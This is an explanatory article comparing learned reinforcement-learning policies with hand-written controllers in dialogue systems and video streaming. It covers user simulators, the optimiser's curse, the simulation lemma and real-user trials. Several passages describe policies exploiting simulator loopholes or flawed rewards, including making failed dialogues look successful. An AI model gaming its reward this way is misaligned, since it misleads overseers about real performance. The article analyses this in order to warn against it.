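# Learned adaptive policies and rule-based controllers: evidence from real users and the problem of overfitting to simulators

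## What are rule-based controllers, learned policies and user simulators?

Many computer systems adjust their behaviour to the person using them. A tutoring program picks the next exercise based on the last few answers, a video player lowers the picture quality when the connection slows, and an automated booking line decides whether to ask another question or check what it has heard. An adaptation policy is the mapping from what such a system has observed of its user and situation to its next action. A rule-based controller is an adaptation policy that people have written as explicit rules or a fixed formula. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted to data or to a numerical reward, usually by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Trial and error on real people is slow and can annoy or harm them, so developers often train policies against a user simulator,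 a program that produces user responses. Evidence from real users is needed to tell whether policies trained this way serve people better than good rules do.

### A booking system as an example

Take a telephone system that books one-way flights. It has to obtain four items, which dialogue researchers call slots: the city of departure, the destination, the date and the time. Because speech recognition makes mistakes, the system also has to decide when to check a value with the caller and when to finish. A designer might write this controller:

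1. If a slot holds a value that the caller has not confirmed, ask the caller to confirm it.
2. Otherwise, if a slot is empty, ask for it.
3. Otherwise, book the flight and hang up.

The rule is adaptive because when a caller rejects "Boston", it empties the slot and asks the question again. With a caller who answers everything plainly, it takes nine actions: four questions, four confirmations and the hang-up. Designers of conventional systems usually drew such a policy as a flow chart. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting systems as expensive to build and often fragile.

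Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues describe the same task as a Markov decision process in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. This is the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each choice affects the choices that follow. The *state* summarises everything so far that matters for the next choice. Each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, so four slots give 3⁴ = 81 states. An *action* is what the system does in one turn. For each slot, it can request the value, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say Boston?"), confirm it implicitly while moving on ("Leaving from Boston. On what day?") or leave the slot out. That makes 4⁴ − 1 = 255 combinations, and hanging up is the 256th action.

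The *transition function* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* is a number that follows each action: here −1 for every action, and +20 for a booking with all four slots filled and confirmed. The *horizon* H is the number of steps over which rewards count, in this case the length of the call. A discount factor γ, which Schatzmann and colleagues set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy π is the one with the highest expected total:

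J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H ]

In this description, only the transition function represents callers' behaviour and the speech recogniser's errors. Without discounting, the three-line rule earns 20 − 9 = 11 points with the plain-speaking caller. Implicit confirmation shortens the call to six actions and earns 14. A system that asks for all four slots at once, confirms them all at once and hangs up would earn 17 if callers supply all four and the recogniser gets them right. If callers often leave two out, or if long answers cause recognition errors, the ranking of the three policies can change.

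In practice the system cannot observe the true state because speech recognisers make errors. In public places and cars, they got 15% to 30% of words wrong at the time of the review by Young and colleagues. A *partially observable* Markov decision process therefore replaces the single state with a belief, which gives a probability for every possible state. The system updates the belief after each utterance, and the policy uses it to choose an action.

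### Finding a policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does not need the transition probabilities in advance. Q-learning, one of its simplest algorithms and the one that Schatzmann and colleagues applied to the flight task, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. The estimates start out arbitrary, and after each turn the algorithm corrects one of them:

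Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

On the right-hand side, Q(s, a) is the old estimate, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the state the call has reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action a′ available in s′, and γ discounts it by one step. The square bracket is therefore a new estimate that includes one piece of new evidence, the reward r. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

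Suppose three slots are confirmed and the fourth is known. The system asks the caller to confirm the fourth, and the caller says yes. The reward is −1, and in the new state hanging up has an estimated value of 19. The term in brackets is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 19 = 16.1. If the old estimate was 4 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16.1 = 5.21. Over many calls, the 20 points for a booking come to influence the estimates for earlier actions, including the opening question.

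The algorithm also has to try actions that look poor, because otherwise it can't correct an estimate that is too low. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value, and lowers ε as training goes on. If every action is tried repeatedly in every state and α shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates converge on the values of the best policy for whatever environment supplied the experience. That takes many calls. The flight task has 81 × 256 = 20,736 state-action pairs, and Schatzmann and colleagues ran 100,000 training dialogues for each policy, though their corpus contained 697 real dialogues.

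### Learning from people, from records and from simulators

Online learning repeatedly runs the current policy and updates it using the results. Offline learning trains a new policy on a fixed set of records produced by some other policy, and the new policy does not interact with users until training ends. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) places a common method between the two, in which the algorithm learns from a buffer of all past experience and keeps adding to it.

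*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes how a policy was learned from records of real calls to NJFun, a telephone system that gave information about things to do in New Jersey. The system began by choosing at random among actions that its designers considered sensible in each state. The team then counted how often each action had led from one state to another, treated the fractions as transition probabilities, computed the best policy for the resulting Markov decision process and installed it. They kept the set of states small because real dialogues were scarce, but there were still 2⁴² possible policies.

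A record contains the caller's response only to the question that the system asked, not to others it could have asked. An offline policy can therefore lead callers into situations that the records hardly cover, which Levine and colleagues count among the central difficulties of offline learning. A simulator responds to any action, so an algorithm can learn online inside it, quickly and without real callers. But the policy is then fitted to the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from those of real callers.

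### Kinds of user simulator

The classic hand-written simulator works from an agenda. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, gives each simulated caller a goal, such as a central bar that serves beer, and a list of details to obtain, such as its address. The simulator turns the goal into a stack of things to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom, and takes one or more items off the top at each turn. It adds new items in response to what the dialogue system says. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about price, the simulator puts a correction ("No, beer please!") on top and the answer about price beneath it. The researchers had no dialogues to learn from, so they set the simulator's probabilities by hand and trained a policy on 60,000 simulated dialogues.

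*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) presents an agenda-based simulator of users booking cinema tickets. The simulator draws its goals from 280 labelled dialogues, and it deletes slots or swaps their values in some messages to imitate errors of language understanding. *MUSE* (2026) points out that the rules for such simulators take a lot of labour to write and are hard to extend to new tasks.

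A fitted simulator takes its probabilities from recorded dialogues. The simplest kind, the bigram model, counts how often each user response followed each system action. It has no goal, so one simulated caller can ask for London and later agree to Paris. The Levin model adds some conversational structure. When the system requests an item, one probability determines whether the user supplies it, and others determine how many further items the user volunteers. The Pietquin model adds simple representations of the user's goal, memory and satisfaction. The flight-booking study fitted all three to its 697 dialogues. Agenda-based simulators can also be fitted. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, kept the stack and estimated the probabilities of the random decisions around it from real user data.

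Most developers who train assistants today use a role-play simulator, a general language model prompted to act as the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the most widely adopted form, which needs only an instruction and an intent, and no human data. One variant takes the opening message from a real conversation, and another adds a description of the user's persona. *τ-bench* (2024) includes a task similar to the booking line, in which a language-model agent handles airline reservations for a customer played by a second language model and has to follow a written policy document. In one case the document forbids changing a basic economy ticket, so the agent must refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

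Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models trained as helpful assistants simulate users poorly, because they write orderly, cooperative messages and seldom end a conversation. They trained a model on the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a summary of what the user wants and the conversation so far, it predicts the user's next message or that the user leaves. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that simulators of this type sound natural but wander from the task, while prompted assistants stay on task but sound less natural. They trained their own model first on real user turns and then with reinforcement learning, using one reward for conveying the user's whole intent and another for fooling a classifier that separates real users from simulated ones.

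*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also brings back the agenda, as an explicit stack of goals. A language model first pushes, pops or modifies goals on the stack, or leaves them unchanged, and then writes the message.

Where users do not speak, a simulator can replay recordings instead of generating a conversation. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several qualities, and the player chooses a quality for the next one. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a policy to make this choice using network traces, which are records of a connection's speed over time. For each chunk, their simulator calculates the download time from the chunk's size and the trace. It subtracts that time from the seconds of video waiting to play, adds the length of the new chunk and records any stall.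 It simulates 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. The viewer is represented only by the reward, a formula that credits picture quality and penalises stalls and abrupt changes in quality.

### Between rules and learning

A designer could improve the booking rule by skipping confirmation whenever the recogniser's confidence exceeds 0.7, and could choose that threshold by testing several values on recorded calls. The controller would still be rule-based, because a person fixed the rule's form and used the data only to set one number. Learned policies usually contain rules too. The one in the flight-booking study could not confirm an unknown slot or request a known one, and it had to hang up once all four slots were confirmed. The algorithm learned only when to confirm, whether to do so explicitly, and how many slots to handle at once.

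Video streaming offers the clearest example of a controller that combines rules with learning. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) compared several controllers on a public television site. One sets the video quality using a formula based on how much video is buffered. Another, model-predictive control, plans several chunks of video ahead, using the harmonic mean of the last five speed measurements as its forecast of connection speed. The paper's own system, Fugu, keeps this planner but replaces the forecast with a neural network that predicts how long a chunk will take to arrive. Recorded downloads are enough to train that network. Pensieve uses a neural network to make the whole decision, so training it requires an environment that responds to a series of choices, as Yan and colleagues explain.

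| Design | What people fix | What data or reward fix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The whole mapping | Nothing | The three-line booking rule |
| Tuned rule | The form of the rule | A few numbers | Confirmation below a confidence threshold |
| Learned predictor in a fixed controller | The planning method and its objective | The forecast | Fugu |
| Learned policy within hand-written limits | States, reward and permitted actions | The choice among permitted actions | NJFun |
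| Learned policy without such limits | Inputs, reward and the list of actions | Every choice | Pensieve |

Language-model agents can be partly learned and partly rule-based. Training shaped the model, but its behavior in a particular service may follow rules in its prompt. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has instructions on when to ask the customer a question in short text and when to generate a page with a form. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains the agent itself with reinforcement learning and tests it on airline and retail tasks, among others.

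### Better than what?

A claim that a learned policy works depends on the baseline, the policy researchers compare it with. Summaries often do not distinguish between comparisons with random choice, with a static script and with a good adaptive rule.

Beating random choice shows that the choice of action matters in the task and that the policy learned something useful in training. NJFun's exploratory system chose at random among sensible actions, so beating that system alone would not show how the learned policy compares with one written by a competent designer. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared it with standard hand-designed policies.

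A static script asks every user the same questions in the same order and confirms each answer. If a learned policy beats it, the reason may be that the policy adapts to users, or that the script was badly chosen. Even if adaptation explains the result, learning may have been unnecessary, because a rule with a confidence threshold also adapts. To measure what learning adds, researchers need to compare the policy with an adaptive rule that has access to the same information and whose parameters have been tuned with similar care. With language models, they can also compare the trained model with the same model before training, which measures the effect of training but doesn't show whether a rule would do as well.

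Suppose a learned policy averages 14 points with real callers under the flight task's scoring, while random choice averages 3, a static script 11 and a well-tuned adaptive rule 14. The learned policy then gains 11 points over random choice, 3 over the static script and none over the adaptive rule.

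## Why can a policy that wins in simulation lose with real users?

A policy's score in a simulator is an estimate of its value with real users, and the estimate always contains some error. Write J(π) for the value of policy π with real users and Ĵ(π) for its value in the simulator. Then

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

where the error e(π) depends on the policy. If simulated callers never hang up, for example, a policy that asks many questions gains more from the omission than a policy that asks few. When a developer compares a learned policy L with a rule R, the simulated lead is

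Ĵ(L) − Ĵ(R) = [J(L) − J(R)] + [e(L) − e(R)]

A simulator can be badly wrong about every policy and still rank them correctly, if it overestimates them all by the same amount. The ranking reverses with real users if the simulator overestimates the learned policy more than the rule-based controller, and the difference is larger than the learned policy's simulated lead. Training makes this more likely because it searches for a high simulated score, which overestimation raises just as much as real improvement does.

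### The optimiser's curse

Suppose training produces 100 candidate policies, each of which would complete 60% of bookings with real callers. The simulator estimates each policy's completion rate with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer keeps the policy with the highest estimate. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy would appear to complete about 73% of bookings (60 + 2.51 × 5) but would still complete only 60% with real callers.

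A rule with a true value of 0.65 would also have an error in its simulated score. But if its designer never used the simulator, the rule wasn't chosen for that error, so its score would average 0.65. If the rule's error has the same spread as the learned policy's, the learned policy would score higher in roughly nine out of ten simulated comparisons, yet do worse by 0.05 with real callers. Tuning the rule on the simulator would inflate its score too. Choosing the best of ten equally good thresholds would add 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.08, which is enough to erase the learned policy's apparent lead.

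Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in a study of business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest simulated score and π* the policy that is truly best. Then

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*)

The left-hand inequality holds because no policy is truly better than π*, and the right-hand one holds because no policy scores higher in the simulator than π̂. Since π* does not depend on the simulator, the last expression averages zero if the simulator's errors do, and the winner's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

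The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives a formula for the expected range, and half of that range is the expected maximum. In the booking example, the winner's expected score is 0.68 with 10 candidates, 0.73 with 100 and 0.76 with 1,000.

The example is close to a worst case, because all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. Policies from a single training run usually resemble one another and share many errors, so choosing among 100 of them produces a smaller overestimate than choosing among 100 unrelated ones. Real differences in quality also reduce the overestimate, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an expected overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler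 (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

Part of the error in a simulated score is sampling noise. If a policy completes 60% of bookings and the developer tests it on only 100 simulated calls, the measured completion rate will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Testing on new calls from the same simulator easily reveals this noise, but it can't reveal errors in the simulator itself, which would remain even after a million calls.

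Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate. If a developer expects the candidates' true values to vary around 0.60 as widely as the errors do, the best estimate for a policy that scores 0.73 is about 0.66, halfway back to the average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. This is a serious difficulty here because the spread of a simulator's errors is hard to know without tests on real users.

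The same problem occurs in robotics. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) examines policies trained on a random sample of simulated physical settings, such as different masses and amounts of friction. On average, the best score on the sample overstates the best value any policy can reach, even if the errors in the settings average zero. The overstatement tends to shrink as the sample grows. But the proof assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. That assumption may not hold for a simulator of people, which may leave out something that all real users do.

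### How small errors add up over a conversation

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the basic result on this kind of error, the simulation lemma. If every transition probability and expected reward in a simulator is close enough to the truth, every policy's simulated value is close to its true value. How close the probabilities have to be depends on the number of states and the length of the horizon.

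A later form is easier to calculate with. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let ε_R be the largest error in an expected reward. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every next state, and let ε_T be the largest such sum. For a horizon of H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual bound as

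|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

The second term grows roughly with the square of the horizon. At each step, up to ε_T/2 of the probability can go to the wrong next states, and an error early in a conversation can eliminate the reward from every remaining step.

Suppose real users leave with probability 0.05 at each turn, simulated users never leave, and the simulator's rewards are correct. The simulated probability of staying is 0.05 too high and the probability of leaving is 0.05 too low, so ε_T is 0.10 and ε_R is zero. Over 8 turns the bound is 0.10 × 8 × 7 / 4 = 1.4 points out of a possible 8.

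Over long horizons this bound is too pessimistic, because it can count the same conversation as going wrong more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two environments still agree, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards, their bound is

H − (2/ε_T) [1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᴴ]

| Turns | Highest possible total | Usual bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
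|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 39.0 | 22.6 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr proved this by constructing two environments that reach the bound exactly. One gives a reward of one point at every step, and the other is the same except for a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. A user giving up and leaving is an example of such a move.

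If B bounds the error in each policy's simulated score, the learned policy's score may be B too high and the rule's B too low, so only a simulated lead of more than 2B guarantees a real one. In the 8-turn case, that means a lead of more than 2.5 points out of 8. For the same reason, the policy that is best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to 2B with real users.

The lemma assumes that the simulator and the real environment have the same states, that the system can observe them, and that rewards have an upper limit. It also requires the simulator to be accurate for every action in every state, including those that the recordings hardly cover. The flight task's list of states leaves out the caller's patience, which affects what happens next. The 697 recorded dialogues would have to average 30 turns to try each of the task's 20,736 state-action pairs once. Jamieson's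 *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* calculates how much data such accuracy takes when an algorithm may query any state and action at will. The standard guarantee for all policies at once needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of states. Nobody can query real callers this way, so ε_T is unknown in practice, and the lemma is more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a simulator.

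More recorded dialogues reduce only some of a simulator's error. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simulator that learns from recorded data and groups similar states. Part of its error comes from scarce data and shrinks as recordings accumulate. Other parts come from grouping states that differ in value, from the habits of the policy that collected the data, and from a model whose form can't reproduce the real probabilities. A bigram model of callers, which doesn't represent their goals, has the last problem no matter how many dialogues developers train it on.

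### A worked example of exploitation

The optimiser's curse needs only random errors. Simulator exploitation involves an error with a definite direction, and two candidates are enough to show it.

Suppose a booking system earns 20 points for a successful booking and loses 1 point per turn. When callers stay to the end, as simulated callers always do, a learned policy succeeds 98% of the time and takes 8 turns, while a rule-based controller succeeds 80% of the time and takes 5. The learned policy scores 0.98 × 20 − 8 = 11.6 and the controller scores 0.80 × 20 − 5 = 11.0. The three extra turns lose 3 points but add 3.6 by making more bookings succeed, so training in this simulator favours the longer conversation.

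Now let real callers leave with probability q = 0.05 at every turn, including the last. A caller who leaves makes no booking, but the turn still costs a point. For a policy that takes n turns and succeeds with a share s of the callers who stay, the value is

J = 20 s (1 − q)ⁿ − [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / q

The last term is the average number of turns, because each turn happens only if the caller has stayed through all the earlier ones.

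| | Learned policy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the simulator | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Real callers who stay to the end | 66% | 77% |
| Real callers who get a booking | 65% | 62% |
| Average turns with real callers | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Value with real callers | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The simulator overestimates the performance of both policies, the learned one by 5.3 points and the rule by 3.1. This difference of 2.2 points is larger than the learned policy's simulated lead of 0.6, so the rule wins with real callers by about 1.6 points. The rule would still win if callers left much less often, as long as the chance of leaving was above about 1.1% per turn. Running more simulated calls would not reveal the problem, because simulated callers never leave, and the learned policy is better with callers who stay.

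The cinema-booking simulator that Li and colleagues built leaves out customers who walk away mid-conversation. A dialogue ends only when the system signals that it has finished or when the conversation reaches a turn limit.

### What simulators get wrong

The simplest cause of a misleading score is behaviour missing from the simulator, such as users leaving or changing their minds. Li and colleagues' simulated customers keep the same goal throughout, and the researchers proposed adding goal changes as an improvement. A policy trained on such customers can safely treat an early answer as final, so it gets no practice with someone who decides halfway through to see a different film.

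A simulator can include the right behaviour and still have too little randomness. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes role-play simulators as nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Even a simulator with the correct average can overstate a policy's success. If half of all callers tolerate 5 turns and half tolerate 11, but the simulator gives every caller the average tolerance of 8, an 8-turn policy reaches the end with all the simulated callers but only half of the real ones.

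A simulator can miss rare cases even if its common responses vary as much as they should. If one caller in 500 has some unusual need, a corpus of 697 dialogues has a one-in-four chance of containing no such caller, and a simulator fitted to it may then never produce one. If the policy makes a mistake that loses 400 points on each of these calls, the average loss across all calls is 0.8 points, which is more than the learned policy's simulated lead in the example above. Rare network conditions can cause the same problem for designers of video players.

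Data can also lack common situations if the system that collected them never produced those situations. Suppose the old booking system confirmed every city. Its recordings then contain no callers who discover a wrong city only at the end. A simulator fitted to these recordings still produces a response in that state, but the response comes from the model's assumptions, not from people. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this by adding two terms in its bound, the model's error on the recorded data and how far the new policy departs from the one that collected them. A simulator that predicts held-out recordings well may therefore still be wrong about a policy that behaves very differently from the old one.

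Kearns and Singh's algorithm counts a state as known only after it has tried every action there many times. It merges all other states into a single state that gives no reward and cannot be left. If real rewards are never negative, a policy can't appear better than it is by heading for unknown states. But the algorithm also plans visits to unknown states to gather data, which on a booking line would mean experimenting on callers.

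The remaining cause is a wrong reward. The formula that scores the conversation can measure the wrong thing even when the simulated users behave exactly like real ones. In a small example from Li and colleagues' simulator, no showing meets the customer's requirements and the system correctly says so. The simulator counts this as a failure because the customer has no ticket, although a real customer would find that answer more useful than a ticket to the wrong film. The researchers acknowledged that it could be called a success, but judged that the choice made little difference to comparisons between algorithms.

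### Wrong reward or wrong user model?

A simulator's user model can give the wrong probabilities for what users do next, and its reward can give the wrong value to what they did. In the usual form of the simulation lemma, these errors are ε_T and ε_R, respectively. Because they accumulate differently, an ε_R of 0.1 can shift a policy's value by at most 2 points over 20 turns, while an ε_T of 0.1 can shift it by up to 7.2.

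If the reward arrives only once, at the end, its error doesn't accumulate at all. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a bound for this case, with a final reward between 0 and 1:

value error ≤ ε_eval + min(1, H ε_sim)

Here ε_eval is the error in judging the outcome, and ε_sim is the share of probability that the simulator misplaces at each step. With an ε_sim of 0.05 and 8 steps, the simulator can contribute up to 0.4, while an ε_eval of 0.1 adds 0.1 regardless of the conversation's length. But ε_eval can also be large, since a developer who counts completed bookings without checking whether they were the right ones could misjudge most of the calls.

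If the user model was wrong, the policy scores lower with real users than it did in simulation, even when the developer calculates the score with the same formula. In the worked example, the score drops from 11.6 to 6.3. If only the reward was wrong, the score does not drop, but the policy still serves users badly. The developer will then notice the problem only by measuring something else, such as complaints or whether callers come back. Training on real people would fix the wrong user model but not the wrong reward.

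In the worked example, the result also depends on the reward. With real callers, the learned policy completes more bookings than the rule, 65% against 62%, and loses only because its conversations are longer and the reward subtracts 1 point per turn. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't determine the right penalty, which depends on how much callers value their time. If the right penalty is below about 0.28 points per turn, the learned policy is better, even though many callers leave.

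Errors in the user model and errors in the reward are harder to separate when the simulated user's responses also determine the reward. Li and colleagues warned that a policy can learn to exploit loopholes in a fitted simulator, making failed dialogues look successful. For example, if a simulated customer accepts the wrong ticket, the user model is faulty, and if acceptance counts as success, the reward is wrong too.

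An experiment can isolate the effect of the simulator by changing nothing else. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* trained several assistants, each with a different simulator, from the same initial model and with the same algorithm, scoring instructions and judges. The judges were two language models that scored whole conversations. Because an assistant can also overfit to its judges, the study used three other language models as judges when testing the assistants on a benchmark of real tasks.

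## Have learned dialogue policies beaten hand-written ones with real users?

In several trials between the early 2000s and 2017, learned dialogue policies helped real users complete more tasks than hand-written policies did. But most of the hand-written policies were simple, and two of the trials had fewer than 20 participants. Users also rarely rated the learned systems higher, even when they completed more tasks with them.

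### When to ask and when to confirm

NJFun, the New Jersey telephone guide, learned its policy from 311 calls by 54 AT&T employees. Singh and colleagues then tested it on 124 calls by 21 other employees. Callers were given tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that opens in the morning. A call counted as a success only if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time. Success rose from 52% in the training calls, where the system chose at random, to 64% in the test calls, with a p-value of 0.059, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

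The learned policy opened with a broad question ("How may I help you?") and usually asked narrower ones if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed answers that had low speech-recognition confidence scores, but the score above which it stopped confirming differed for the activity, the place and the time. The gain came from callers who already had some practice, with success rising from 46% to 69% on their third to sixth tasks. On the first two tasks, success fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. Callers' ratings of the system did not change significantly on any of five questions.

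The researchers never ran a hand-written policy with callers. Instead, they searched the 311 training calls for ones whose random choices happened to match those of a hand-written policy. Each of five standard policies had between 5 and 15 matching calls. The best of them, which asked open questions and confirmed every answer, succeeded in 7 of 11 calls (64%). The learned policy succeeded in 10 of its 12 matching calls (83%), but the difference isn't statistically significant. The algorithm had also picked the learned policy partly because of those 12 calls, so the 83% is subject to the optimiser's curse. With new callers, the learned policy succeeded 64% of the time, the same rate as the best hand-written policy in its 11 calls.

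*Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, 2006) compared a learned policy with a hand-written one in TownInfo, a system that helped people find hotels, bars and restaurants. The hand-written policy confirmed an answer explicitly when the recogniser's confidence fell below a hand-tuned threshold, and implicitly otherwise. The learned policy came from records of flight-booking calls. To reuse it, the team relabelled its slots, so that a request for the destination city became a request for the type of food. Each of 18 users did five tasks with each policy, and the rest of the system stayed the same.

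With the learned policy, users believed they had found what they were looking for in 81.8% of dialogues, compared with 67.6% with the rule. Dialogues were also shorter, averaging 11.6 turns instead of 14.9. Users rated the two about equally, at 2.67 and 2.75 on a five-point scale.

Lemon and colleagues attributed the difference to the hand-written policy confirming more often and returning repeatedly to any slot it had not filled. The repeated returns caused trouble for people whose speech the system had difficulty recognising. The learned policy could skip an unfilled slot, which did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so even an incomplete search produced a short list. The researchers acknowledged that a better hand-written policy could include the same strategies, but pointed out that learning had revealed them.

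### Choosing words to suit the user

Janarthanam and Lemon (2010), in *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied a system that talked people through setting up a home broadband connection. For each piece of equipment, it chose between a technical name ("broadband filter") and a description ("small white box"). The better choice depends on what the user knows, which the system has to work out during the conversation.

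It did this by recording whether the user knew each technical name, starting with "not sure". The record changed to "no" if the user asked for clarification after hearing the name, and to "yes" if they responded appropriately to the instruction. Using a technical name therefore also tested the user's knowledge, but risked confusing them.

The researchers fitted a user simulator to only 12 recorded dialogues and trained the policy on about 5,000 simulated dialogues with a mix of novices, intermediate users and experts. The reward was adaptation accuracy, the share of wording choices that suited what the user knew at the start. Because the simulated users' knowledge followed patterns, the policy could learn to generalise between items. For example, when a user asked about the "ethernet cable", the policy then described the ethernet light and socket instead of naming them.

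The hand-written policy used the same notes, but only those about the item being mentioned. It used the technical name for every item until the user asked about that item, then switched to a description. Suppose a novice knows none of ten names, and each item comes up twice. The hand-written policy makes the wrong choice at every first mention and the right one at every second, so its accuracy is 50%. A policy that switches to descriptions for all items after two questions gets 18 of the 20 mentions right, or 90%.

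In the trial, 17 students used the rule and 19 used the learned policy. A hidden human operator, who did not know which policy was running, labelled what each student said, so speech recognition errors could not affect the results. Adaptation accuracy was 63.9% with the rule and 84.7% with the learned policy. Training had maximised this measure, so the number of correct connections is better evidence. Students with the learned policy made 99.8% of their connections correctly, against 84.7% with the rule, and finished about 11% sooner. They also rated the equipment easier to identify, but the two groups' answers to seven other questions, including whether the system had adapted well, did not differ significantly.

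The rule had done better in simulation than several other hand-written policies, but the team wrote it without expert knowledge of the domain. Janarthanam and Lemon left open whether the learned policy would beat one carefully written by an expert.

### How much to tell the user

*Adaptive Information Presentation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Rieser, Keizer and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger trial of how a telephone system should present restaurants in Cambridge. The researchers randomly assigned 131 users to one of two versions and collected 836 calls. The hand-written version always recommended a single restaurant. The trained version usually summarised the matching restaurants before recommending one, and it could also add details. The two versions shared the rest of the system, including a dialogue manager with its own learned policy.

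The trained version of the system offered a suitable restaurant in 68.1% of calls, compared with 58.4% for the hand-written version, and supplied all the requested details in 43.0%, compared with 34.8%. But only 57.9% of callers said they had found all the information they wanted with the trained version, compared with 64.6% with the hand-written one, though this difference could be due to chance. Longer prompts may have put some callers off. Callers recruited locally gave the trained version a lower score for voice quality, although both versions used the same synthetic voice.

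The objective gains are also less certain than one would expect from the number of calls. Some callers came from local advertising and others from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Local callers got more complete results with either version, and they made 45% of the calls to the trained version but only 33% of those to the other. Comparing the versions within each group and averaging the results reduces the gain in fully completed calls from 8.2 points to about 6.6, which is no longer statistically significant. The gain in suitable offers also shrinks but remains significant. Many people also called several times, and the test treated all their calls as independent.

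A similar presentation policy had already beaten a recommendation-only rule in simulation, but there the simulated user only had to choose an item. Improving that step may not improve the whole call as much. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) found that test results for single components don't always match a dialogue system's overall performance.

### Can a reward be 18 times higher?

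In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) reported much larger gains for an in-car music player. Their learned policy controlled when the system stopped asking questions and presented the matching songs, and whether it read them out or put them on a screen. They reported that the policy received on average 50 times more reward than the baseline in simulation and almost 18 times more with real users.

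The baseline imitated the average behaviour of six people who had secretly played the part of the music player in an earlier experiment, so it was not a hand-written rule. The program that derived it found no pattern in when these people chose to present results, so the baseline presented them at random in 48% of cases. It did find that they tended to read out lists of up to three songs and put longer ones on the screen. The baseline copied this with no upper limit on how many songs it could display, and in simulation it once displayed 283.

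The reward penalised long lists very heavily. It subtracted 20.2 points per turn and scored each list on the screen with a curve that peaked at about 15 songs and then fell ever more steeply. In one simulated dialogue, a single list cost the baseline about 18,700 points. The average scores were as follows:

| | Imitated operators | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | −1,741 | 44 | 1,785 |
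| Real users | −628 | 38 | 666 |

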